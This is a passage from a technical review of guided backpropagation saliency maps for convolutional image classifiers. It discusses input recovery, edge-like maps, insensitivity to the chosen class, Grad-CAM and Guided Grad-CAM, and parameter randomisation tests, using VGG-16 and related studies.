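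Dong and colleagues use the filtered signals to weight the feature maps in a high-resolution class heatmap, then turn the heatmap into an outline of the defect. On 399 images of electrical commutators, their outlines overlapped with the true defects 7.24% more than those of the best earlier heatmap method. This result supports the procedure as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of the threshold.

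This rule also recovers the input in a random network. Its average top factor is $\mathbb E[v\,\mathbb 1[v>\delta]]$, which is positive for any threshold. If $\delta$ is the median of the positive signals, the rule discards the weaker half of them, and the signal-to-noise ratio in one patch falls by only about 17%.

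## What the map shows in a trained network

Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation recovers the image when the filters are random and favour no direction. Training concentrates the filters on patterns that help with the task, so the part of an active filter that is perpendicular to a patch may no longer average to zero, and the proof does not carry over. They acknowledge this and give a separate, less rigorous argument for trained networks. They conclude that the guided map then recovers only the patches of the image that excite the trained convolutional filters.

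### Patches that drop out

A patch appears in the map only if at least one first-layer unit that takes it as input is on and receives a positive signal. With random filters, some unit is almost always on. If the 64 filters in VGG-16's first layer were random, each would be on with probability one half, so the chance that all of them are off would be 1 in $2^{64}$.

Trained filters can leave a patch without any active unit. Nie and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional drawing in which all the filters lie in one cone and patches in another cone, the "dead zone", activate none of them. Suppose the filters point at −30°, 0° and 30°. Each is active only for patches less than 90° away, so patches between 120° and 240°, a third of all directions, activate no filter. The forward mask blocks the signal at such a patch, however strong the signal is.

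First-layer filters often respond to edges, so Nie and colleagues expect the first layer to filter out patches without edges. For example, a row of six pixels might have the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and two filters the weights (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Of the five two-pixel patches, only the one across the edge gives a positive pre-activation, and only with the filter (−1, 1). If that unit receives a backward signal of 1, the guided map is (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0), which shows the edge but not the rest of the bright half.

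The last step of the backward pass adds up copies of the first-layer filters, each multiplied by a positive number. If a filter's weights add up to zero, as they do here, so do the values it adds to the map. The map from a network with only such filters could show where brightness or colour changes, but it could not reproduce an evenly lit surface. Real networks also have filters whose weights do not add up to zero, and biases that can keep a unit on over a uniform patch. Edge filters do not always appear in the first layer either, as Springenberg and colleagues found with their network.

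Higher layers can also remove a patch from the map. The weave of a carpet may activate many edge filters in the first layer, but the signal from the score can reach those filters only through active units in every layer above. If few units in the last convolutional layers are active over the carpet, little signal reaches that part of the map. According to Nie and colleagues, the trained weights control which patches have such an "active path" to the logit.

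This matches what they saw in VGG-16. The trained network's guided map kept only some of the patches, unlike the random network's.

### One picture for all dense units

Nie and colleagues then argue that the dense layers hardly affect which patches appear. Let $F_{\text{conv}}(x)$ be the picture that the convolutional layers return for an image $x$, and let $v_{mk}$ be the rectified backward signal at unit $m$ of the first dense layer when the pass starts from class $k$. If every dense unit sends back the same picture, the guided map is

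$$s_k(x) \approx \frac{\sum_m v_{mk}\,F_{\text{conv}}(x)}{\sum_m v_{mk}} = F_{\text{conv}}(x).$$

The class affects only the total strength of the signal, which the normalisation removes.

There is little evidence that different units send back almost the same picture. Nie and colleagues inferred this for two units, picked at random from VGG-16's first dense layer, by plotting histograms of their incoming weights. The histograms were very similar, and both looked like narrow normal distributions.

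However, a histogram does not show which weight belongs to which input, so two units can have identical histograms and unrelated weights. If the weights are independent and normal with mean zero, the cosine similarity between the two units' backward signals is about 0 before rectification and about 0.32 ($1/\pi$) after it, so the rectified signals are somewhat similar but far from identical. Narrow weight distributions do not make the maps more alike either, because normalising a map removes its scale.

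The equation also adds up separate pictures, one for each dense unit, whereas the guided rule adds up the signals before rectifying them, which generally gives a different result. The equation is therefore better treated as a hypothesis about trained networks. Its main support comes from experiments in which some layers have random weights.

### VGG-16 with partly trained weights

Nie and colleagues ran two series of such experiments on VGG-16. In one, they loaded the trained weights up to a chosen layer and left all later layers random. The chosen layers were conv1-1, conv3-1 and conv5-1, the 1st, 5th and 11th of the 13 convolutional layers. They compared the results with those from the fully trained network.

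More of the image disappeared from the guided map as the number of trained convolutional layers grew. But the map hardly changed between the network trained up to conv5-1 and the fully trained one, even though the first still had random weights in its last two convolutional layers and all three dense layers. Those layers hold about 128 million of the network's 138 million parameters, or 93%.

This series also shows that guided backpropagation can remove the background without a trained classifier on top. The random upper layers contain no information about which parts of a photograph belong to a cat, so the removal must come from the trained convolutional layers. Most likely, fewer of their units are active over the background, as the dead-zone argument predicts.

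In the other series, they loaded all the trained weights except those of a single layer, which they left random:

| Layer with random weights | Guided map |
|---|---|
| conv1-1 | blurry |
| conv3-1 | clean, with much of the background |
| conv5-1 | clean, without the background |

Nie and colleagues conclude that earlier convolutional layers affect the map more than later ones, even though conv1-1 has fewer than 2,000 parameters and conv5-1 has more than two million.

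But randomising one layer does not isolate what that layer does, because it also scrambles the input to every trained layer above it. When conv3-1 is random, the background may return because conv3-1 no longer filters it out, or because the later layers are less selective on input unlike what they were trained on. Similarly, the blur must come from combining a random first layer with later layers trained on different input, since a fully random VGG-16 also has a random first layer and its guided map keeps fine detail.

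Nie and colleagues judged all of these maps by eye and gave no similarity scores, though they got consistent results when they repeated both series on several other photographs. Their finding about the first layer conflicts with that of Adebayo and colleagues, who reported that guided maps stay almost unchanged whichever layer is random. A bug in the code behind Adebayo and colleagues' result explains at least part of the conflict. Sixt and colleagues report that the bug kept guided maps identical when early layers changed.

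A guided map of a trained VGG-16 thus shows which parts of the image excite its early and middle filters, but little about how the dense layers turn those features into a decision. Developers often build a classifier by taking a network trained on ImageNet and retraining only its dense layers for a new task. These experiments suggest that two classifiers built this way should have nearly the same guided map for a photograph, even if one identifies dog breeds and the other judges whether the picture is well composed.

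### Comparison with an edge detector

If the map mostly shows edges, it should resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network.

Nie and colleagues compared guided maps from a trained VGG-16 with the output of one of the simplest edge detectors, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. For the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, this gives a 1 at the fourth pixel and zeros elsewhere, much like the guided map (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0). On three photographs, the two looked very similar at first glance, but the detector marked every change from left to right, while the guided maps left out some of the background.

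This detector is a weak baseline in one respect, because it gives zero along a level horizon, where brightness changes only from top to bottom. A trained network can have filters for edges in many directions. The output of a detector that covers all directions would probably look even more like the guided map, though it would still mark the edges in the background.

Adebayo and colleagues made a similar comparison on three images with Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. They scored how closely the maps of several saliency methods matched the output of an edge detector, using SSIM and a measure based on histograms of gradients. The second measure divides each picture into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, counts the edge directions in each cell, and correlates the counts of the two pictures. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output.

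Adebayo and colleagues also tested how much the map depends on parts of the image other than edges. They multiplied a photograph by the output of an edge detector, which blackened everything except the edges, and drew the maps again. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the maps of the original and the edges-only picture looked alike. This is more informative than a resemblance between two finished pictures, because it shows that removing the surfaces from the input hardly changed the map. However, they used only one image and compared the maps only by eye.

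They warn that people can easily mistake edges for an explanation. An edge detector applied to a photograph of a bird outlines the beak and wings, which a person would also expect a classifier to use. Someone who expects the network to rely on the beak may take the outline as confirmation, although the detector is not connected to any classifier.

### Why one convolutional layer draws edges

To explain the resemblance, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and a score that adds up the whole feature map:

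$$S(x)=\sum_{i,j}\max\big(0,\,(w*x)_{ij}\big).$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is on and 0 if it is off. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km},$$

where $*$ flips the filter, as convolution does in mathematics. The gradient at a pixel thus depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. In a uniform area, these units are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value and the area looks flat. Near an edge, some are on and others off, which produces a different value. The edge is therefore visible even if the filter is random.

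The score weights every unit by +1, so no backward signal is negative and guided backpropagation produces the same map as the gradient. In the experiment with this network, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all behaved like edge detectors. The analysis alone therefore does not explain why, in a deep network, guided maps look like edge drawings while gradient maps look like noise.

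In a deep network, the gradient arrives at the first layer with mixed signs, so neighbouring active units can add the filter in one place and subtract it in the next. The guided rule lets only positive signals through, which brings the first layer closer to the situation in the small network. The signals still differ in strength from unit to unit, so uniform areas may not look perfectly flat. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply to stacked convolutional layers.

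These differences in signal strength also distinguish a guided map from the output of an edge detector, which treats equally sharp edges alike wherever they are. In a guided map, the edge of a cat's ear can be bright while an equally sharp edge in the carpet is faint, because units in later layers send more signal to the ear. The map is closer to an edge drawing weighted by how strongly the convolutional layers respond to each region. It therefore contains some information about the network, unlike an edge detector's output, but much less than its detail suggests.

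### Alignment with the input

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* gives a single explanation for several methods that discard negative signals or relevance, including guided backpropagation and RectGrad. The paper claims that these methods combine the weights of active units into a vector that points in nearly the same direction as the layer's input. It calls this "alignment" and measures it by cosine similarity.

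The basic reason takes one line of algebra. Let $x$ be the input of a layer without biases, $w_j$ the weights of unit $j$, $R_j^+$ the rectified signal that arrives at the unit, and $T$ the signal that the layer passes down. Then

$$x\cdot T = \sum_{j\ \text{on}} R_j^+\,(w_j\cdot x)\ \ge 0,$$

because $w_j\cdot x$ is positive for every unit that is on. This holds for trained weights as well as random ones. For the true gradient it can fail, since the signals may be negative. Biases weaken the result, because a unit with a positive bias can be on even when its weights point slightly away from the input.

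The inequality does not guarantee a close resemblance. In the six-pixel example, the dot product of the row and its guided map is 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.41. The map is aligned with the input but is missing half of the row.

The paper's proofs that the alignment is close assume either weights that favour no direction or perpendicular weight vectors of equal length. In the second case, it is easy to see what comes back. If all weight vectors have length 1 and the signal at each active unit equals its activation, the layer returns

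$$T=\sum_{j\ \text{on}}(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j .$$

The map shows the part of the input that lies along the active weight vectors, at its original strength, and omits the rest. For example, the patch (0, 1) is the sum of an even brightness, (0.5, 0.5), and a difference, (−0.5, 0.5). If the only active filter points in the direction (−1, 1), the map shows the exact difference and none of the even brightness.

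Trained networks satisfy these assumptions only in part. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters of 27 weights each, and at most 27 such filters can all be perpendicular to one another. Each of the last convolutional layers has 512 filters of 4,608 weights, so its filters could all be perpendicular, but training need not make them so. The paper's tests on VGG-16 found that trained weights favour some directions. The maps lost colour in the low layers and background in the high ones.

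The loss of background is consistent with Nie and colleagues' results for partly trained networks, and the loss of colour is expected if many low-layer filters respond to changes in brightness. The two accounts also give the same outcome for random networks, but they differ on whether the backward signal is independent of the activations. The alignment account describes recovery one layer at a time, which makes it easier to ask what a particular trained layer leaves out. The proofs are in a supplement to the preprint.

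### How well "reconstruction" fits

For a random convolutional network, "reconstruction" is close to literally true. For a trained one, it is a fair description of the parts of the image that appear, but it does not explain which parts those are. That depends on the trained convolutional filters, and neither theory predicts it for a given photograph. The separate claims also rest on different kinds of support:

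| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| One layer of random filters returns each patch on average, up to scale | Proved |
| One layer without biases never returns a signal that points away from its input | Proved for any weights |
| Recovery persists through many random layers | Approximate derivation, confirmed by experiment |
| All dense units of a trained network send back the same picture | Assumed from the histograms of two units |
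| Trained convolutional layers remove background | Observed in VGG-16 |
| Randomising an early layer changes the map more than randomising a late one | Observed by eye in VGG-16 |

The word can also mislead by suggesting that the map contains everything the network has kept of the image. Training a decoder is a better way to find out what the network has kept. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes patches from the input of a convolutional layer, one per image, and fits a small network that predicts each patch from the layer's output at the same position. It uses 40,000 images for training and 8,000 for validation.

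A decoder can recover much of what the guided rule drops, because it can use negative outputs and learn how to combine the channels. In VGG-16's first layer, for instance, each patch has 27 numbers and produces 64 pre-activations. If 27 of the filters are linearly independent, those pre-activations determine the patch exactly, including its colour and average brightness. The guided map may still show only an edge there. An area left blank in the map can therefore contain information that later layers receive and use.

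## Whether the map depends on the class

If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, a map that explains the network's score for "cat" should differ from one that explains its score for "dog". The two maps may overlap where the classes share evidence, such as fur. But if painting over the cat's face lowers the cat logit and doesn't change the dog logit, only the map for "cat" should mark the face. Guided maps usually fail to differ in this way. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues drew both maps in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, and the two were nearly the same.

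### How class information enters and fades

The forward pass doesn't depend on which class the user picks, so neither do the forward mask and the pooling switches. The class affects the map only through the first step of the backward pass, where the guided rule keeps just the positive weights between active units and the chosen logit.

This first rectification already makes the weights for different classes more alike. Suppose three active units respond to pointed ears, floppy ears and fur, with weights of (3, −2, 1) to "cat" and (−2, 3, 1) to "dog". Their cosine similarity is −0.79, so they are close to opposite. After rectification, the weights are (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), with a similarity of 0.1.

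Every further ReLU layer has a similar effect. Where both signals are positive, both survive. Where they have opposite signs, the rule removes the negative one and with it part of the difference. For wide dense layers with independent random weights, one can calculate how fast the two signals converge. If they have a cosine similarity of $\cos\theta$ before a rectification, the similarity afterwards is

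$$\frac{1}{\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

The next set of random weights roughly preserves this value, and the next rectification raises it again. Two logits with unrelated weights start at 0:

| Rectifications | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two signals | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Without backward rectification, the similarity stays near 0 at every layer, which is why the plain gradient gives different maps for the two classes. The calculation applies only roughly to VGG-16, which has 15 ReLU layers, because trained weights are not random and convolutions mix only neighbouring positions.

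Nie and colleagues attribute the loss of class dependence to VGG-16's first dense layer because they think its units send back nearly the same picture. The similar weight distributions they cite do not establish this, but repeated rectification would help make the pictures alike.

Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence directly in trained networks. For each of 200 ImageNet images, they replaced the backward signal at a late layer with five random vectors, sent each one down separately, and compared the resulting signals at each layer. The median cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for guided backpropagation and for most of the other modified backward rules they tested. This is higher than the 0.92 for random layers, perhaps because the forward mask also pulls both signals towards the layer's input.

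In convolutional layers, they computed the similarity separately at each position, so a value of 0.99 means that two classes send nearly the same mixture of features to a given position. One class may still send more of that mixture to the cat and the other more to the dog.

They also proved why this happens for the $z^+$ rule. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The columns of such a matrix span a cone of directions, and under mild conditions each further matrix narrows the cone until a single direction remains. The starting class can then change only the strength of the relevance. The proof does not cover guided backpropagation, because its rectification makes the backward pass nonlinear.

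### Changing the unit or the logit

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether a map is specific to the unit where the backward pass starts. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, and stored the forward masks and pooling switches. They then started the backward pass from either the most active unit, another unit picked at random, or a random positive mixture of all units. The maps barely differed, particularly when the pass started at the class scores. This was true for the deconvnet, the plain gradient and DeSaliNet, their version of the guided rule.

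They concluded that the map depends mostly on the masks and switches and very little on the chosen unit. To measure how much information about the image the masks and switches contain, they trained decoders to reconstruct images from a network's output together with the masks, the switches, or both. With both, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the masks alone. The switches therefore contain more information about the image than the masks do, although the guided map looks almost as clear without the switches.

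The maps tended to mark the main object in the photograph, whichever class unit they started from. A separate test used maps of the highest-scoring class to outline objects in 4,276 images. Only 215 of the 445 object categories were among the classes the networks had learned. The outlines overlapped the true objects by about 56% with the guided rule and 46% with a fixed blob that ignored the image. A map can therefore locate an object reasonably well even when the network has no class for it, so good localisation is not evidence that the map depends on the class.

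Nie and colleagues made a larger comparison, using 10,000 ImageNet images and both a trained and a random VGG-16. For each image, they picked two logits at random, drew a normalised map for each logit, and measured the distance between the two maps (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences). In both networks, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. In the trained network, guided backpropagation had a slightly smaller average distance than the deconvnet, and its maps were the cleanest and had the least class information.

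The two studies disagree about the gradient, which Mahendran and Vedaldi found as insensitive as the other methods. The difference may come from how they compared maps. Two gradient maps can look alike to a person because their specks are in the same part of the image, even though the values at individual pixels are unrelated and the pixel-by-pixel distance is large. The distance was also large in the random network, which has learned nothing about any class. A large distance therefore shows that the gradient map changes with the logit, but not that the change marks evidence for the class. The small distance for guided backpropagation is easier to interpret, because two maps that are nearly equal at every pixel cannot give different explanations.

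Sixt and colleagues ran a similar test on their 200 images, using SSIM to compare the map for each image's true class with the map for a random logit. For the converging methods, which include guided backpropagation, the two maps were almost identical, with an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Noise may partly explain those lower scores, since it lowers SSIM by itself, but it cannot explain a score near 1.

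They suggest that researchers overlooked the problem for years partly because popular test collections, including ImageNet, usually have only one kind of object per image. If that object is a dog, a map that outlines every prominent object looks like a correct explanation of "dog". Researchers also had no ground truth to compare a map with, and could blame the network when a map seemed unreasonable.

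### Adversarial images

An adversarial image contains changes that are too small for a person to notice but make the network misclassify it. The fast gradient sign method produces one by moving every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the network's error. Nie and colleagues used it on a photograph of a panda until VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably between the original and the altered image, while the guided and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same.

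Input recovery would be expected to give this result, since the image had hardly changed. A viewer would see the outline of a panda as the explanation for both "panda" and "busby". But the comparison was made by eye on one photograph, and the test isolates the effect of the class less well than the random-logit test because the image and the chosen class change together.

Other methods also produce stable maps under attack. Gu and Tresp (2019) applied three kinds of attack to ImageNet images in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* and found that the maps from every existing method they compared looked the same before and after. They regard this as a fault because the explanation should change when the network's decision changes.

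Selvaraju and colleagues treat stability as a strength. They altered their photograph of the cat and dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to $6.5\times10^{-17}$, yet their own method, Grad-CAM, still located the cat when they requested a map for that class. The two views are compatible. Such a low probability means only that the tiger cat logit is about 37 below the airliner logit. The cat's features may still raise the tiger cat logit, and a map of that logit can correctly mark them. But a map meant to explain why the network chose "airliner" should not look like the earlier explanation for "boxer".

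### Differences in strength

Gu and Tresp dispute the claim that guided maps contain no class information. They retrained VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs that often contain several kinds of object. For each validation image with several labels, they compared the guided maps of every pair of classes present. The maps were positive at almost exactly the same pixels, but their average values differed, which is hidden when the maps are normalised for display. The difference, as a share of the larger average, ranged from 0 to 0.8, and at 0.8 one map is five times as strong as the other.

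The map's overall strength depends on the class, but it is a single number for the whole image, so it cannot distinguish the pixels that support the cat from those that support the dog.

They propose subtracting one map from the other as a remedy. They first divide each colour channel of each map by the sum of its values, then subtract and keep only the positive differences. The division removes the difference in strength that they measured. For example, the maps (8, 4, 4) and (2, 1, 1) both become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so subtracting them gives zero everywhere. If the second map is instead (1, 2, 1), it becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and the result is (0.25, 0, 0). The remedy therefore works only if the maps also differ in pattern, and those differences may be small ones that the display enlarges.

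A short workshop paper by Gu and Tresp gives some evidence that these small differences are useful. On adversarial images, the area highlighted in the subtracted maps moved from the dog's head to its body and the background. When Gu and Tresp perturbed the pixels that the maps marked for the wrong class, the network recovered more of its accuracy than it did with maps from other methods.

They also describe the result as an explanation of the difference between two logits. That is not strictly true, because subtracting two guided maps generally gives a different map from starting the backward pass at the difference of the logits. Sixt and colleagues object to a similar subtraction for $z^+$ maps because the backward signals still converge.

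### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) gets its class information from a much shorter backward pass. It produces a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer, whose units respond to fairly complex features, such as parts of objects, but still correspond to positions in the image. In VGG-16, this layer has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 positions before the final pooling.

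Selvaraju and colleagues first run the image through the network and store the feature maps $A^k$. They then compute the true gradient of the chosen logit $S_c$ with respect to these maps, which takes a backward pass through only the top of the network. Averaging the gradient over all $Z$ positions of a feature map gives one weight for that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

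The weight estimates how much feature $k$ raises or lowers the score. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero:

$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Suppose there are two feature maps of 2 by 2 positions. One responds to pointed ears and has the value 4 at the top left and 1 at the bottom left. The other responds to a dog's muzzle and has 1 at the top right and 5 at the bottom right. All other values are 0. With weights of 0.5 and −0.3 for "cat", and −0.3 and 0.5 for "dog", the heatmaps are:

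| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for "cat" | 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Heatmap for "cat" | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum for "dog" | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 2.5 |
| Heatmap for "dog" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The two heatmaps cover opposite halves of the image because Grad-CAM keeps the negative weights, which cancel evidence, and rectifies only the final sum. When Selvaraju and colleagues left out this rectification, the heatmaps sometimes covered other objects, and the error in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

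When the guided rule replaced the true gradient inside Grad-CAM, the localisation error fell slightly, to 59.14%, but the heatmaps became visibly worse at separating the classes. The localisation score did not reflect this loss because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class. The worse heatmaps are evidence that the guided rule itself removes class information, even when the backward pass covers only the top layers of the network.

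Even a coarse heatmap can help a developer. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM heatmaps covered the face and hair. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

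Grad-CAM's main limitation is resolution. On a 224-by-224 image, each position of the heatmap covers 16 by 16 pixels. Earlier layers have finer grids, but using them makes the heatmaps worse. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) found in *There and Back Again* that features are less sensitive to class closer to the input. The class information still in the gradient at those layers is in how it varies from position to position, and Grad-CAM removes that variation by averaging over the positions.

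### Guided Grad-CAM and its human studies

To get a detailed map that also depends on the class, Selvaraju and colleagues used interpolation to enlarge the heatmap to the size of the image, then multiplied it by the guided map pixel by pixel. They called the product Guided Grad-CAM. For "tiger cat", it showed the cat's stripes, ears and eyes in fine detail and left out the dog. Replacing guided backpropagation with the deconvnet gave similar pictures with more artefacts.

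These maps were tested on workers recruited online. The first study used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 that each contained exactly two kinds of object. Each map was drawn for one of the two, and 43 workers had to say which. The study covered 90 pairs of image and category for each of four methods and collected nine answers per map.

In the second study, 54 workers compared a map from AlexNet with one from VGG-16, the more accurate network. Both networks had classified the image correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16).

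Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with occlusion maps, which record how much the class score changes when a patch covers each part of the image. They calculated the rank correlation between the two kinds of map over 2,510 images. The table gives the results of all three tests, with a dash where they reported none:

| Map | Workers named the right class | Average rating in favour of VGG-16 | Correlation with occlusion |
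|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 53.33% | – | – |
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% | 1.00 | 0.168 |
| Grad-CAM | – | – | 0.254 |
| Deconvnet × Grad-CAM | 61.23% | – | – |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% | 1.27 | 0.261 |

Guessing between two categories would give 50% accuracy, so workers who saw a guided map did no better than chance. They did somewhat better with deconvnet maps, which is consistent with the slightly larger distance between those maps for different logits. They did clearly better with Guided Grad-CAM, but still named the wrong class almost 40% of the time.

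The ratings are harder to interpret. Workers who saw only guided maps gave VGG-16 an average rating of 1.00, although the same maps did not help workers identify the class. They may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps looked cleaner, not because they could see better reasons for the decision. Testing this would require a less accurate network with cleaner maps, which the study did not include.

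### What the product adds

In Guided Grad-CAM, the heatmap supplies the location and the guided map supplies the detail. Let $G^c$ be the guided map for class $c$. If guided maps for different classes share one pattern $G$ and differ only in strength, so that $G^c \approx s_c\,G$, the product is

$$L^c \odot G^c \approx s_c\,\big(L^c \odot G\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $L^c$ is the enlarged heatmap. The class then affects the pattern only through the heatmap, which varies smoothly over distances of about 16 pixels. Any finer detail comes from $G$ and is the same for every class.

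The human study fits this account. Workers were 61.23% accurate with both the guided and deconvnet products, even though they had done better with the deconvnet alone than with guided backpropagation alone. This suggests that they relied on the location. Showing them the Grad-CAM heatmap alone would have tested this, but the study's four methods did not include it.

The occlusion test did include Grad-CAM alone, and multiplying it by the guided map raised the correlation only from 0.254 to 0.261. However, fine detail could hardly improve the correlation in that test, because covering a whole patch does not show which pixels within it matter. Selvaraju and colleagues considered patches of 35 by 35 pixels a good compromise for occlusion maps.

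Sixt and colleagues found the same pattern in a related method, which uses a class-sensitive rule in the dense layers and a converging rule in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, the dense layers could strengthen or weaken regions of the map but not change which details appeared there. Consistent with this, Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Grad-CAM maps change little when the top layers have random weights.

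The product works best when the classes occupy different parts of the image, as the cat and the dog do. It helps much less with "tabby cat" and "tiger cat", because both heatmaps are likely to cover the same animal, so the product will show the same stripes for both. A user can check whether the stripes depend on the class by multiplying the tiger cat heatmap by the guided map of an unrelated class. If the stripes look the same, their presence in the original product is not evidence that the network used them to recognise a tiger cat. To test whether it did, one would have to remove the stripes from the photograph and see whether the tiger cat logit falls.

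## Whether the map depends on what the network learned

A network stores what it learns in its parameters, mainly its weights. Replacing them with random numbers makes the network's scores meaningless, so a map that explained the old scores should change. Adebayo and colleagues based one test on this idea and another on scrambled training labels, and concluded that guided backpropagation fails. Later work confirmed that the layers near the output hardly affect the guided map, but also showed that the original conclusion was too strong.

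### The argument

The argument against guided backpropagation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a trained network must change when the network loses what it has learned.
2. Guided maps do not change when random numbers replace the network's parameters.
3. Guided maps therefore do not explain the trained network.

How strict the first premise should be depends on what the map is for. Adebayo and colleagues point out that every method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or data that leave its maps the same. An edge detector ignores the network completely, so its output is useful for finding edges but not for finding a fault in the network. They also allow that a map that ignores the network's parameters could still reflect its architecture, and could be useful where the architecture alone is informative enough.

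The test can only provide evidence against a method, because a method can pass it with maps that explain nothing. For example, a program that filled every map with fresh noise would pass, since no two of its maps would be alike.

### Replacing the weights

The parameter randomisation test has two forms. Cascading randomisation starts at the layer that produces the logits and works down, redrawing the map after each step. In Inception v3 this took 17 steps, each replacing the weights, biases and batch-normalisation values of one more block of layers. Single-layer randomisation randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. Adebayo and colleagues drew the new values from a truncated normal distribution, and got the same results with a uniform one.

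They also tested two small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). One network had two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 1,024 units, and reached a test accuracy of 99.2%. The other had only dense layers, with 2,500 and 1,500 hidden units, and reached 98.7%.

To compare the maps before and after, they computed the rank correlation of the signed values and of the absolute values. For ImageNet they added SSIM and the measure based on histograms of gradients. They left these two out for the digits and clothes, whose mostly blank images do not suit measures designed for photographs. The results of cascading randomisation were:

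| Method | Effect on the map | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes, with the signed correlation falling to about zero almost at once | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | No change on any network or dataset | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change on any network or dataset | Fails |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Still looks like the original, but with scrambled signs | No simple verdict |

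The verdicts involve some judgement, since the test has no threshold for how much a map must change. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed among the highest plotted, close to those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM passes and the other two fail. This may be because Grad-CAM heatmaps are smooth blobs, which can have a high SSIM even if they cover somewhat different regions. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) notes that two of the six methods in the single-layer test received neither a pass nor a fail.

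Other researchers got the same result for guided backpropagation with a different network, ResNet-50. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied cascading randomisation to this network, using 1,000 ImageNet images, and measured rank correlations. RectGrad, the variant of the guided rule with a higher threshold, failed as guided backpropagation did.

### Later layers and early layers

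Adebayo and colleagues wrote that some of the methods they tested are independent of both the model and the data used to train it. Wang and colleagues repeated this claim in 2024, naming guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The claim is overstated for guided backpropagation, and part of the evidence for it came from faulty code.

The bug that Sixt and colleagues found, which hid the effect of early layers on guided and Guided Grad-CAM maps, casts doubt on one of the most striking examples in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Adebayo and colleagues trained Inception v4, a later version of the same classifier, to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Their guided maps of one X-ray looked almost the same with the trained weights as with completely random ones. The bug may have produced this match, because the random network differed from the trained one in its early layers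 too.

A guided map consists of copies of the first-layer filters, so changing those filters should change the map's fine detail. Consistent with this, Nie and colleagues found that maps from partly trained versions of VGG-16 changed more when an early layer had random weights than when a late one did.

Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascading test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images. They tested methods including the deconvnet, RectGrad, several kinds of layer-wise relevance propagation, and DeepLIFT. For one group of methods, which included guided backpropagation, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the randomisation had reached some of the convolutional layers. The other methods were sensitive to the parameters throughout. DeepLIFT was the only method with a modified backward rule that passed the test.

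They claim only that the maps are independent of the parameters of later layers, whereas the original conclusion covered the whole model. This narrower claim still counts against guided backpropagation. In VGG-16, the last layer's weights determine how much each of 4,096 features counts for or against a class. If the map stays the same when these weights are random, it cannot show how the network weighed the features, although it may still show what the early layers respond to.

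### Why the starting signal stops mattering

Replacing the layers above some layer $k$ with random ones doesn't change the activations, forward masks or pooling switches up to $k$. The backward pass through those lower layers can differ only because a different signal arrives at $k$. The map therefore changes little if the lower layers turn different signals into nearly the same result.

Sixt and colleagues' experiment with random starting signals tested this directly. Their measure, cosine similarity convergence, compares the signals that two random vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ at layer $k$ produce at each lower layer $l$:

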